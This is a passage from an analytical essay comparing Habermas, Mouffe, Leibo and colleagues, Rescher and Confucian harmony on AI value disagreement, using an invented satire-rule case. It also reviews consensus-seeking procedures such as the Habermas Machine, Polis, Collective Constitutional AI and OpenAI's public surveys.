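Knops's argument is weakest in its account of how the process moves forward. In his model, one person acts, expects a certain response from another, and revises her picture of him if he responds differently. Knops treats predicting each other and agreeing with each other as the same goal, but people can learn to predict each other without coming to agree. After a year of complaints, the developer might know exactly which jokes will appal believers, and the believers might know exactly how satirists will defend those jokes, yet the two sides could still want opposite rules.

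### Four verdicts that still differ

| | Habermas | Mouffe |
|---|---|---|
| What a remaining objection shows | Nobody has yet justified the rule to everyone, or the matter calls for a compromise | Someone has lost, as someone always does |
| What the loser is owed | Reasons she could accept, at least for the procedure, and a chance to win with better arguments | An admission that the winners made a choice, recognition as a legitimate opponent, and a chance to win later |
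| What counts as improvement | More of the people affected could accept the rule for good reasons | More opponents treat each other as adversaries and have a real choice of rules |
| When discussion may stop | For now, when people need a decision; in principle, when no good objection is left | For now, when someone takes responsibility for a decision; in principle, never |

If complaints about the satire rule stopped, Habermas would want to know whether its opponents had been persuaded or frightened. If they had been persuaded, he would take the silence as a good sign. Mouffe would be more suspicious. Even if nobody had been threatened, people might have stopped imagining a different rule. She warns that too much emphasis on consensus makes people apathetic, and she rejects the idea that a society could be so well ordered that it no longer needed dissent.

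The accounts also differ on what a developer should write to a believer whose view has lost. On Habermas's account, the developer has to give her a reason she could accept for the rule or, failing that, for the procedure that produced it. On Mouffe's account, it may tell her that it chose against her view and can't prove her wrong. Saying this is more honest when the two sides share no reason that would settle the matter, but it is also easier to abuse, because a developer could send a similar letter about almost any rule.

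Suppose that 48% of people still oppose the rule after two years, but opponents who used to threaten satirists now campaign peacefully. Mouffe would count this as a major success. Habermas would welcome it, since threats distort argument, but he would say the rule was no better justified than before. If fair argument then reduced the opposition to 10%, he would see progress, while Mouffe would see one side becoming dominant and worry about how the remaining 10% could still be heard.

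The two accounts therefore remain distinct, even though both could use the same hearings and review dates. Staff who measured success by acceptance would try to shrink the opposition, while staff who measured it by the quality of the contest would try to keep the opposition organised.

### Whether people would converge in the end

Whether to aim for acceptance depends partly on whether people would ever agree under better conditions. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, argue that AI developers should not assume they would. Most of these researchers work at Google DeepMind, but they write in their own names.

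"Societal and Technological Progress as Sewing an Ever-Growing, Ever-Changing, Polychrome Quilt" argues that much work on AI alignment relies on an "Axiom of Rational Convergence". According to this axiom, rational agents with enough time, information and reasoning ability, and without bias or coercion, would all arrive at the same correct beliefs, values or plans. The paper compares the axiom to Euclid's parallel postulate, which geometers can replace to get a different but equally consistent geometry. Without the axiom, the paper no longer treats disagreement as a mistake to be corrected, and the question changes from how to align AI with human values to how people can live together. The quilt in the title comes from the American philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing a quilt together rather than to getting a clearer view of some deep truth.

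Leibo and colleagues give several reasons for dropping the axiom:

- Some disagreements persist even when people have more education, information and time to think.
- People disagree about what makes an argument good. Some look to experiments, others to sacred texts or the wisdom of elders.
- A culture may punish breaches of its important rules and its silly ones in the same way, so its members can't easily tell which of their values outsiders might share.
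- Anyone who tries to put a single vision of the truth into practice risks coercing people who don't fit it.

They argue that even a goal as widely shared as preventing human extinction doesn't avoid the problem. People who agree on the general goal still have to decide which costs are acceptable and which parts of human life they most need to preserve.

Leibo and colleagues cite Mouffe, along with the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen, for the view that a society can be stable even though its members will never resolve their disagreements. They also cite her for the claim that courts, legislatures and habits of compromise hold people together without shared foundational values. This uses only part of her theory. Mouffe also requires adversaries to be committed to liberty and equality, and she asks whose power a settlement reflects. Leibo and colleagues care more about whether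 the settlement prevents destructive conflict. If region C had been quiet for ten years, they would have more reason than Mouffe to be satisfied.

It is less clear who believes the axiom. Habermas expects agreement only on moral questions and leaves people to differ about the good life. The quilt essay's main example is a proposal by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004). His *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* suggested that a powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Leibo and colleagues shorten his definition with an "etc.", which leaves out an important condition. The encyclopedia article *Coherent extrapolated volition* quotes that condition as "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges". LessWrong's entry on *Coherent extrapolated volition* also quotes Yudkowsky as saying that an AI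 applying the idea to one person should act only on the coherent parts of what that person would want, and otherwise keep satisfactory options open.

A reader made this objection under the online version of *Societal and technological progress*. The reply was that whoever measures where values converge will do so from inside a particular culture, and the result may look just like an imposed agreement to people in other cultures. The reader seems to describe Yudkowsky's proposal correctly, but the reply is right that it would be difficult to carry out. The satire case raises a further problem, because an assistant that acted only where everybody's wishes converged would decline to write the joke, which is what the believers want.

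Persistent disagreement doesn't prove Leibo and colleagues right, any more than it proved Mouffe right. Some of Leibo and colleagues' evidence even fits the axiom, which concerns people without biases. They cite research on motivated reasoning, the bias of reasoning towards conclusions one already favours.

But defenders of the axiom can't dismiss every stubborn dispute by saying that conditions weren't good enough, because then no evidence could count against the axiom. A better test is to look for a trend. Physicists never had a perfect vacuum in which to drop a feather, but they could pump out more air and see whether the feather fell faster. Similarly, if people with more time, better information and less fear disagreed less about satire, that would be some evidence of convergence. Leibo and colleagues agree that the question is empirical, and they read the evidence as unfavourable. The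 historical evidence seems more mixed. Almost every government now condemns slavery, which many defended in 1750, although wars and revolts, as well as argument, helped bring about the change.

Leibo and colleagues' position is easier to defend when they recommend only that people proceed as if deep differences will last. However, they also distinguish disputes that better information might resolve from disputes between incompatible values. If people can't easily tell which of their own values others might share, a developer will struggle to sort disputes this way. Its engineers might treat the whole dispute over satire as a conflict of values and never check whether the jokes provoke violence.

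### Stability, coercion and legitimacy

Leibo and colleagues also need some agreement. They point out that members of a legislature can hold opposing values as long as they follow its rules, but the members still have to share those rules. Leibo and colleagues concede that peaceful coexistence often relies on widely held procedural norms and on condemnation of extreme acts such as war crimes. They add that people made these norms at particular times and defend them for practical reasons.

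This position is consistent, and it requires less agreement than Habermas or Mouffe does, because people can follow a norm without believing in it. The position is least helpful when people dispute the procedure itself. If people in region C object to having their votes pooled with everyone else's, the developer can't appeal to a shared practice of pooling votes.

Leibo and colleagues describe four things that can keep a rule stable. People may think the process was valid, as when someone accepts a judge's ruling against him. The state may force people to obey, as the US government did when it enforced school desegregation after *Brown v. Board of Education*. Powerful groups may uphold a system because they benefit from it. Finally, people may keep doing what they have always done.

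Dissenters who believe the process was valid have a reason to accept a rule as legitimate, though that belief may be mistaken, whereas force gives them a reason only to comply. A legitimate rule may still need force behind it. Troops enforced desegregation, but the case for it rested on equal rights. State governments had also used force to maintain segregation, which remained stable for decades.

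Leibo and colleagues aim to prevent destructive conflict, which is a good aim, and they don't claim that every stable rule is legitimate. But a developer can't justify its satire rule just by showing that it has prevented conflict. People in Region C might put up with the rule only because they have no other assistant. Another reader of the online essay raised the related worry that some practices are atrocities, which outsiders should oppose even if a community considers them essential to its culture. If the victims are too frightened to protest, someone who looks only for open conflict may miss the problem.

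Theories of conflict have long faced this difficulty. Mouffe (2013), in *Agonistics*, concedes that theorists who think antagonism is permanent have usually ended up defending authoritarian rule as the only way to prevent civil war. She argues that this does not follow, because enemies can become adversaries. Leibo and colleagues rely more on spreading power among many authorities so that no group can dominate. That gives people some protection against a tyrant, but it does less for a minority that all the authorities are content to ignore.

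### Getting on without agreement

The American philosopher Nicholas Rescher also thought that people could live together without consensus, but he relied more on mutual restraint. In *Is Consensus Required for a Benign Social Order?*, a chapter of his book *Pluralism*, Rescher (1995) discusses what he calls acquiescence, a willingness to get on with others without agreeing with them.

Marsonet explains the reasoning behind this in *Pragmatism and Political Pluralism*. People draw conclusions from their own experience, so rational people with different experiences will reach different conclusions. One of Rescher's examples is a species of jellyfish-like creatures in a soupy sea, who might develop a mathematics without numbers because they had nothing solid to measure. He also thought that appeals to what all rational people would accept are circular, much as Rawls's critics said of the word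 "reasonable". This doesn't require people to doubt their own convictions. The believer in region C can remain certain about the prophet and still put up with a rule she thinks is wrong.

Rescher illustrated acquiescence with the 1866 testimony of Robert E. Lee, the defeated Confederate general, to a committee of Congress. When the committee asked whether Southerners were friendly towards the US government, Lee answered only that he believed they "entirely acquiesce" in it.

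As Marsonet describes the goal, a government should try to minimise the number of people who strongly disapprove of what it does, rather than maximise the number who approve. The two goals can favour different rules, as these invented figures for the satire case show.

| Rule | Approve | Mildly disapprove | Strongly disapprove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write for anyone who asks | 520 million | 230 million | 250 million |
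| Write only for users who switch it on | 450 million | 450 million | 100 million |
| Never write | 480 million | 220 million | 300 million |

A developer that wanted the most approval would have the system write for anyone, while one that followed Rescher would choose the switch, although it has the fewest supporters. Rescher's approach considers how strongly people object, which the pooled vote ignored, and it doesn't let one fanatic veto everything. But it also rewards exaggeration. If believers learned that only strong disapproval counted, those with mild objections would have a reason to claim they were outraged, and satirists would soon do the same.

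Lee's testimony also shows a limit of acquiescence. The people he described had just lost a war. Many white Southerners later resisted Reconstruction violently, and by 1877 they and their allies had regained control of every former Confederate state, which did great harm to Black citizens. Defeated people may acquiesce only until their odds improve, and their acquiescence doesn't show whether the arrangement is fair to anyone else. Rescher wanted more than a truce, because he wanted law to enforce mutual respect, but people also have to decide what respect requires. *The notion of acquiescence in political ethics* nevertheless recommends his idea as a guide for liberal democracies, instead of making consensus or dissensus the key principle.

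### How a default can decide the dispute

While people argue, the assistant keeps behaving as it already does, which is a problem for both accounts. Requiring everyone's agreement lets a single objector block any change, and allowing endless challenges before a decision also keeps the existing behavior in place.

Unanimity is very hard to reach even when objections are rare. If each of a panel's 1,000 members independently has a 1% chance of objecting to a change, the chance that nobody objects is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000.

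Suppose the developer launches an assistant that writes the satire. The 480 million opponents ask for a ban, but a single satirist refuses, so the assistant keeps writing it. If the assistant instead declines at launch, the 520 million supporters ask for permission, but a single believer refuses, so it keeps declining. The people and their arguments are the same in both cases, so the difference in outcome comes from the choice the developer made before anyone else had a say.

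| What it takes to change the rule | Result if it writes at launch | Result if it declines at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's agreement | Writes | Declines |
| An end to all challenges, with no deadline | Writes | Declines |
| A two-thirds majority | Writes | Declines |
| A simple majority | Writes | Writes |

Only simple majority rule gives the same result from both starting points. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for a choice between two options, it is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets a single changed vote break a tie. But majority rule doesn't solve region C's problem, and a two-thirds rule meant to protect region C would do so only if the assistant declined to write the satire at launch; otherwise it would protect the satirists.

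Habermas has a partial answer, because his principle (U) tests whether a norm is valid and is not a voting rule. If neither a rule to write nor a rule to decline could win everyone's acceptance, neither is valid, even if one is already in place. A developer that says "there is no consensus for change" misuses his theory unless it adds that there is no consensus for the current rule either. But this leaves the assistant with no valid rule to follow, so someone still has to decide what it does. This is one reason Habermas needs majority votes to interrupt discussion.

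Mouffe would say that keeping the existing rule is also a decision and that the developer is responsible for it. This makes it harder to present the default as neutral, but the existing rule remains the default. Acquiescence also favours the default, since people often put up with a rule because they are used to it. Leibo and colleagues count that kind of inertia among the things that keep societies stable.

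A believer might argue that the assistant should decline while the discussion continues, because the developer can lift a ban next month but can't take back jokes that people have already spread. The satirist could answer that the effects of delay are sometimes irreversible too, since a sketch about a cleric's role in an election is of little use after the election. So neither side can claim that its preferred default merely keeps the question open.

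The developer could instead start with a compromise such as the switch, which is neither side's first choice, so that both would have a reason to keep negotiating. It could also give any rule an expiry date, which would force a new decision. But the developer would still have to say what the assistant will do if the parties fail to reach one, and whichever side prefers that fallback could just wait for it.

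### Harmony as a third ideal

The conference abstract *Value Alignment* (2024) argues that discussion of AI's values has focused on consensus. It proposes an agonistic alternative based on Mouffe and then turns to the Confucian idea of harmony.

In the *Analects*, Confucius says that a noble person seeks harmony but not sameness. An older Chinese story explains the difference. The minister Yan Ying tells his duke that a cook makes good soup by balancing different ingredients, whereas an adviser who only repeats his ruler's opinions is like someone who seasons water with more water. Under consensus, people should accept the same rule; under agonism, they should oppose each other within limits; and under harmony, each side should improve what the other contributes. In the satire case, believers might persuade the satirists to aim at clergy who abuse their power and leave worship alone, and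 satirists might persuade the believers that such jokes can protect a faith from its own officials.

That would be better than a truce, but some satirists want to mock worship itself, and the pursuit of harmony may put pressure on them to give way. Chinese internet users have long joked that a censored post has been "harmonised", after the government's slogan of a harmonious society. The soup analogy also involves a cook, who decides how much of each ingredient to use.

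## Procedures that search for agreement

Anyone looking for agreement in a large group has to choose the question, decide who takes part and decide how to combine what they say. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and the makers of the website Polis have all made such choices. Their procedures collect the views of people who disagree and look for statements that most of them, or most people in every faction, will endorse. Deliberative democrats think that a decision's legitimacy comes from the quality of the reasoning behind it and not merely from a count of preferences (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). These procedures still count preferences at some point, so on this view their legitimacy depends largely on how well people reason before the count.

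### How the Habermas Machine writes a statement

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built an AI mediator at Google DeepMind and named it the Habermas Machine. It works like a mediator who sees each party in a separate room and then proposes terms. The participants, usually five, never speak to one another. A round on one question takes about 15 minutes:

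1. Each participant privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. A second, smaller model predicts from each person's opinion how that person would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several drafts.
5. The participants rank the drafts themselves, and the same voting rule picks the group's initial statement.
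6. Each participant privately writes a critique of it. The system uses the critiques to write revised drafts, and the participants rank those.
7. The participants choose between the initial statement and the best revised one.

The first model learned from statements that earlier groups had rated highly, and the second from the rankings those groups gave. If the second model wrongly predicts someone's preferences, she may never see a draft she would have liked. Suppose a believer from region C writes that nobody should have to depend on a tool that ridicules the prophet. The model has to predict from this whether she would accept satire of corrupt clergy. In a follow-up, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2026) examine how such a system could serve larger groups. They warn that predictions may be less accurate for people who don't naturally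 write in standard English, which would be a serious fault in a worldwide consultation on an assistant's values.

The voting rule, the Schulze method, compares the candidates in pairs, and a candidate that beats all the others wins. If the majorities form a cycle, the method compares chains of victories, and each chain is as strong as its narrowest victory. The earlier vote on whether to write satire for "anyone", only for users who "switch" it on, or "never" produced such a cycle. The chain from "anyone" through "switch" to "never" has a narrowest victory of 65%, while "never" has only its direct victory of 60% over "anyone". The victory of "anyone" over "switch" is also stronger than the chain from "switch" back to "anyone". So "anyone" wins, although 60% of the voters prefer "never" to it.

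The method returns a winner unless there is a tie, so having a winner doesn't show that the group agrees. Tessler and colleagues chose it partly because near-identical candidates don't split the vote, which is useful when one model has written all sixteen. Other rules would fit the same design. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a predecessor of the machine used several, from one that weighed everybody's preferences equally to one that considered only the most dissatisfied participant. Choosing among these rules is part of the normative question, even though the rule takes up only a few lines of code.

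### What the British experiments found

Tessler and colleagues ran their experiments in 2023 with 5,734 adults living in the United Kingdom. To compare the machine with human mediators, they formed 75 groups of six and trained one member of each to mediate, promising a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time, which is a modest lead over amateurs, and this comparison left out the critiques. The machine's statements were also longer (126 words on average, against 105), though people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

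Mediated discussion also left groups less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the share of a group on one side of a question and the share on the other, so a group split four to one scores 60 percentage points. This gap grew by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the proportion that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. In other groups, reading and rating each other's opinions without a mediator didn't change the gap.

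It's less clear that the AI was responsible. In an exploratory analysis, people converged in a similar way when the human mediator's statement had won, which suggests that mediation itself may have caused the convergence. The measure also can't distinguish a lone dissenter who found a good reason to change her mind from one who gave up, because the group goes from 60 to 100 in both cases.

To check whether the machine favoured majorities, Tessler and colleagues used software that places a text on a line between "agree" and "disagree", and estimated how much each side's opinions had contributed to the group statement. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 29% in the initial statements and 36% in the revised ones, so their critiques had some effect. Participants preferred the revised statement about two times in three. This preference held in a further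 experiment where some of the revised statements came from a version of the machine that never saw the critiques, so people weren't just rewarding their own effort in writing them. Still, opinions moved towards the majority more than away from it, with the majority growing in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%.

The last experiment was an online citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to match the British population, who met for an hour a week over three weeks. On five of nine questions, there was some evidence that opinion shifted in the same direction across groups. For example, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, but opinion on Brexit did not shift.

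Religious satire probably resembles Brexit more than the minimum wage, because people's answers reflect who they are. The researchers also screened their questions to reduce the risk of offensive comments, and a question about mocking a prophet would have been an obvious one to drop. All their participants lived in Britain and discussed what it should do. Tessler and colleagues see no reason to think the results depend on anything peculiar to Britain. That may be right for other countries discussing their own affairs, but the three regions in the satire case have no common government and no habit of settling things together.

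### Habermas's objection and other criticisms

Habermas did not give permission for the name. In April 2025 the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that he had distanced himself from the project. According to the blog post *Habermas distances himself from Google's "Habermas Machine"* (2025), he said that Google was apparently using his name for promotion and that the researchers had misunderstood his theory. DeepMind replied that it had "no intention" of using the name for any project or service in future. Alex Ross later wrote in *The New Yorker* that Habermas was horrified when he heard of the scheme (quoted in Simanaitis, *Advantages of the Principled Public Sphere Part 2*, 2026). The name is still in use, including in the developers' own follow-up, posted in January 2026.

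According to the 2024 study, Habermas proposed that agreement will emerge when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. But his principles (D) and (U) define what would make a norm valid rather than predict that people will agree, and he expected many real disputes to end in compromise or a vote. Volpe criticises the machine on similar grounds in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* (2025). As Zaghouani summarises the argument in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), people who deliberate have to presuppose that consensus is possible, but Habermas doesn't ask anyone to organise the discussion around producing it. A system that searches for the most acceptable wording may therefore interfere with people's freedom to work out for themselves what they think and why.

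If five people argue about the satire rule and discover that they can't agree, Habermas could regard the discussion as a success, because they now know that they need a fair compromise. The machine can't produce that result, because it was built to maximise approval and will return the statement most likely to get it.

In *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), Palomo Hernández asks which idea of democracy the designers built into these tools. According to Zaghouani's summary, he finds normative choices in the optimisation goal, the training data and the aggregation method. He and Alvaro Oleart also object to treating democracy's troubles as a technical fault for a product to fix. This objection applies to almost any tool, and a parish council that wants help with a draft can reasonably ignore it. It is stronger when the company whose product is in dispute also supplies the mediator. If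 a developer used its own model to mediate between regions A and C, it would be asking both regions to trust the party they were trying to influence.

In a letter to *Science* in May 2025, the political philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg questioned the machine's apparent objectivity. According to MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, they argue that participants may have trusted the machine because they misunderstood design choices such as the ranking method. Participants did know that an algorithm had written the statements. If some of them endorsed a statement because they thought the algorithm was neutral, part of the effect came from a mistaken belief about the algorithm. Researchers could test this by telling some groups how the system picks the winning statement, or that a person wrote it.

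*A fair Habermas Machine should account for unequal stakes*, the title of a letter by Spang and Coeckelbergh, points to another difficulty. The machine gives each participant's predicted ranking the same weight. In the satire case, someone in region C who can mock the clergy only through the assistant has much more to lose than someone in A who would use it twice a year.

The developers had answered some of this in advance. Their 2024 study acknowledges that people might endorse a statement because it fairly reports a "settled disagreement". The follow-up defines common ground as whatever participants accept for the purposes of the conversation, whether or not they believe it, and suggests that the machine could write statements of the form "we agree on this but not on that". It also cites Mouffe on differences a group can recognise as legitimate, and describes the output as a proposal for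 people to amend or reject.

This is a good defence of a drafting tool, and it brings the machine closer to meta-consensus than to Habermas. But the model that picks the drafts learned to predict approval, so a statement that describes a painful disagreement will be picked only if people are likely to prefer it to one that glosses over the disagreement.

### Endorsing a statement and accepting a norm

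Some features of the machine do fit discourse ethics. Everyone gets the same space to write, and nobody can shout anyone down. Because people write in private, a dissenter in region C could ask for the satire without her neighbours finding out, which she could hardly do at a public meeting.

Sincerity is harder to secure. The follow-up concedes that the machine relies on people reporting their real views, and that some may learn to exaggerate to pull the statement their way. A more serious problem is that participants don't give each other reasons. Each reads and replies to a text that blends everyone's opinions. A satirist may never learn that only one person in his group, not all four, thinks the prophet is beyond criticism, or hear her reasons. The follow-up acknowledges that trust and empathy may suffer too, and that it is still unclear how much this affects whether people continue to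 accept the result.

The participants' own reports suggest that some of them endorsed the group statement without being persuaded of anything new. In 67% of the responses after each round, people said that the final group statement expressed their current view better than the opinion they had written themselves. In 60%, they said that their view hadn't changed. People must therefore have said both in at least a quarter of all responses. In those cases, the statement seems to have expressed something people already thought, which is useful, but it means that the agreement existed before anyone deliberated.

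The bigger difference is that the experiments asked participants whether they personally agreed with a statement, while (U) applies to rules. Five people could sincerely endorse the statement "Religion should be open to criticism, and believers deserve respect," the satirist because of the first half and the believer because of the second. (U) would require them to consider what happens to each person when everyone follows the norm, which they can't do here because the statement doesn't specify what the assistant will do.

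One way to find out whether a group has agreed on a rule is to ask its members separately how it applies to particular requests, such as the one for a sketch about the prophet and the parking machine. Members who give opposite answers have agreed only on the rule's wording. If they give the same answers and can explain to each other why, their endorsement is fairly good evidence that people like them could accept the rule.

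### Larger groups and absent participants

The follow-up aims to mediate among thousands of people, but it warns that asking a model to satisfy everyone at once could produce short, bland statements. It proposes working in layers. A thousand people would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and each table would agree on a statement. The machine would then look for common ground within each group of ten tables, and finally among the ten groups. Participants could inspect the statements at every layer.

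Layers could also filter out minority views. If one person in ten in region C wants the satire, about 35% of randomly filled tables of ten there would have no such person (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), and many of the rest would have only one. The next layer receives only what each table wrote. The minority's view would survive if the machine gave minorities as much weight as it did in Britain and nobody dropped the view at a later layer, but nobody has tested this yet.

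Zaghouani proposes a way to keep views from disappearing. He would score each candidate statement by adding up how much people endorse it, how well it covers the main groups of opinion and how well it represents minorities, then subtracting a penalty for important critiques it leaves out. Each candidate would also need a line naming the value conflict that remains. To find out whether someone's contribution influenced a clause, the system would rewrite the statement without that contribution and compare the two versions. These ideas are sensible, but Zaghouani presents them as a blueprint and hasn't tested them. The four weights in the score determine how far endorsement may be traded against dissent, so he wants participants' representatives to help set limits on the weights before a discussion starts.

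Another obstacle to scale is that people have limited time to deliberate. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website on which AI agents deliberate for their users. An agent interviews its user, keeps notes on her views, and can then join discussions while she is away. It writes an opinion on her behalf, ranks the other agents' proposed statements and may add one of its own. The site picks a winner using the Schulze method and recalculates the result whenever a user corrects her agent. By May 2026 the site had 159 agents, 140 deliberations and 2,404 opinions.

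The agents did not represent their users very distinctively. Low and colleagues scored how similar the opinions in each discussion were, with higher scores meaning more similar. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes averaged 0.745, and those that followed an interview on the specific topic averaged 0.649, though there were only 33 of these. In one discussion, 36 of 54 agents began with the same four words. Agents with longer notes on their users were no more distinctive. Low and colleagues suspect that the agents express the language model's own leanings in place of their users', but they can't yet say which part of the design is responsible.

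If that suspicion is right, a consensus among such agents could largely reflect the one model they share. If 200 million agents from region C accepted a developer's satire rule, the developer might learn mostly how its own model talks about religion. Users can correct their agents at any time, and a weekly email shows them an action that may have misrepresented them. But most people won't read every statement made in their name, and the site was meant to save them that effort.

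### Polis and the product of group support

Polis searches for agreement without generating any text. Participants submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's, but they can't reply to one another. The software then sorts people into opinion groups by how similarly they voted. In 2015 a Taiwanese consultation called vTaiwan used it to find points on which Uber's supporters and critics agreed. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* argues that votes on separate statements miss the reasoning behind them. This is true, but relying on such votes also gives a model less opportunity to attribute to people things they didn't say.

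To find statements with support across the groups, Polis uses a score called group-aware consensus. Christopher Small and colleagues set it out in 2021. For each group *g*, let *A*ᵍ be the number of members who agree with a statement and *N*ᵍ the number who voted on it, including those who passed. The group's estimated support is

*P*ᵍ = (1 + *A*ᵍ) / (2 + *N*ᵍ),

and the statement's score is the product of these values over all the groups:

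score = *P*₁ · *P*₂ · … · *P*ₖ.

The added 1 and 2 keep a few early votes from being treated as conclusive. If three people in a group have voted and all three agree, the group's support is 4/5, not 1. The adjustment makes almost no difference with millions of voters, so the example below omits it. The example also treats the three regions as opinion groups and assumes that nobody passes. The figures for the last two statements are invented, like the rest of the case.

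| Statement | A | B | C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write satire of sacred figures on request | 80% | 52% | 10% | 0.042 |
| Never write it | 20% | 48% | 90% | 0.086 |
| Write it about the conduct of clergy, but not about worship | 70% | 70% | 60% | 0.294 |
| Respect all religions | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0.857 |

As in the Nash bargaining solution that Levine and colleagues use, one very small number makes the whole product small. Permission won the pooled vote with 52%, but it ranks last here because only 10% of region C supported it. The limited permission scores seven times as high. A group's size makes no difference, which protects small groups but also gives them something close to a veto. If support in C fell to 1%, the score could not exceed 0.01, even with full support everywhere else.

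The score depends heavily on how the groups are drawn. Suppose the software divides region A into two groups, say its cities and its countryside, with 80% support for permission in each. Permission now scores 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.52 × 0.1 = 0.033, and the ban scores 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.48 × 0.9 = 0.017. Their order has reversed, although nobody has changed a vote. Polis makes this kind of manipulation harder by forming its groups from voting patterns rather than a map. But those patterns depend on which statements people have submitted, and an organiser can decide which to allow. Laclau and Mouffe's point that power shapes the groups themselves also applies to clustering software.

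"Respect all religions" has by far the highest score, but it doesn't resolve any disagreement, since a satirist may think that he respects a religion by taking it seriously enough to mock it. Low and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared ten ways of producing a consensus statement. No method came first both at representing everyone and at giving a policymaker something to act on. The exact rankings don't mean much, because two language models did the judging on only ten discussions, but the trade-off is what one would expect, since people agree more easily with a statement that doesn't require anything of them.

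A developer could reduce the problem by ranking only statements that specify what the assistant will do with a fixed list of requests. The limited permission would then come first. It would leave 320 million people opposed (90 million in A, 150 million in B and 80 million in C), although its score of 0.294, about what a statement would get with two-thirds support in every group, makes it look like a respectable compromise. A believer among the opponents may consider clergy part of what is sacred, while a satirist may find the exemption for worship insulting. The developer can use the score to decide where to look for a settlement, but would still owe these people an answer.

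### A constitution from public votes

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, used Polis to find out what would happen if members of the public wrote a model's constitution. Saffron Huang and colleagues described the results in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). About 1,000 American adults, selected to resemble the population in age, sex, income and region, submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Polis found two opinion groups, which agreed on most things.

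The researchers removed irrelevant and duplicate statements, kept those with high group-aware consensus and reworded them as instructions for training. About half of the resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public's version put more emphasis on impartial information and on accessibility for disabled people. It excluded statements that ranked the common good above individual liberty, or the reverse, because the two groups disagreed about them. Settling the satire dispute requires such a ranking, so the method left out the information that would have been most useful for it.

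Anthropic then trained one small model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's own. The two did equally well at language and mathematics, and people found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias across nine social categories, such as age, religion and disability. On contentious subjects, it tended to reframe the question in positive terms, where the other model might refuse to answer. A user in region A who asked for a biting sketch about a prophet might therefore have received a cheerful piece about the value of humour in faith, which would satisfy neither him nor the believer.

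These were research models. The clearest effect on Anthropic's products came in March 2024, when it added a principle on respect for disability rights to Claude's constitution and credited the public exercise with it. Participants had no say in which of their principles Anthropic adopted, and people outside the United States, who also use Claude, could not vote on any of them. The experiment was still more open than anything Anthropic's competitors had tried, because the public wrote the proposed principles as well as voting on them. It shows that a company can turn public votes into a working model without obviously making it less capable. The company must therefore have other reasons for not doing so routinely, and some could be good. For example, a sample of 1,000 Americans has no better claim than Anthropic's staff to decide what Claude may say to users in Jakarta.

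### OpenAI's surveys

OpenAI first paid ten outside teams to design procedures, through its Democratic Inputs programme in 2023. Moats and Ganguly (2025) interviewed some of the teams for *Bringing AI participation down to scale* and concluded that the projects shared several largely unstated assumptions. Moats and Ganguly encourage other forms of participation, perhaps from outside the technology industry.

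OpenAI then surveyed the public about its own rulebook, the Model Spec. *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked alternative answers to questions on which people's values differ, and explained their choices. OpenAI had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec and found that respondents mostly agreed with the rulebook. It turned the disagreements into proposed amendments, adopted some of them, and deferred or rejected others.

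The comparison is a sensible way to find faults in a rulebook, because judging an answer is often easier than criticising a rule. But agreement in such a survey means less than it seems to, because participants could choose only among the answers in front of them, much as voters in the satire case could choose only between writing and declining. They also answered separately, and nobody had to justify a preference to someone it would affect, so the survey aggregates opinions, even if the written explanations contain material for an argument. The survey also averaged only about 50 people per country, far too few to show what minorities within a country think.

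In January 2026 OpenAI released a successor dataset, CoVal, which includes people's rankings of answers and the criteria they gave for judging them. Researchers can use it to see whether two people who prefer the same answer do so for the same reason, which they can't learn from Polis votes or endorsements of a group statement. Publishing the data also lets outsiders dispute OpenAI's reading of it, but does not commit OpenAI to training its models on the criteria.

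OpenAI kept the final say throughout. Participants in the 2025 survey were more willing than the company to let the model produce political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI declined to make that change because of the risk of mass individual targeting. That was probably the right decision, since the danger falls mainly on people who weren't in the survey. OpenAI also explained its decision publicly, whereas people outvoted in a pooled vote get no explanation. But the participants who disagreed had no way to make OpenAI reconsider.

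## Procedures for challenging the values in a system

Research on "contestable" and "agonistic" AI seems to offer people whom a developer has overruled a way to reopen its decision, but researchers use these words for three different things:

- Exposure: a system shows a user views that differ from her own.
- Appeal: someone disputes a particular output or decision and asks for a different one.
- Rule change: contestation in the full sense, where people challenge the rule itself and can get it changed.

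Suppose the assistant declines to write satire of sacred figures, and a satirist in region A asks for the sketch about the prophet and the parking machine. With exposure, the assistant explains the believers' objection and the case for mockery. With an appeal, the satirist persuades the assistant or a member of staff to make an exception, and gets his sketch. Neither procedure changes the rule, so the next satirist has to go through the same process.

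Only a procedure for changing the rules gives the losing side what Mouffe and Pettit think it is owed. Exposure to opposing views helps people argue against them, and repeated appeals can show that a rule works badly, but a developer can offer plenty of both without giving up any control over its rules.

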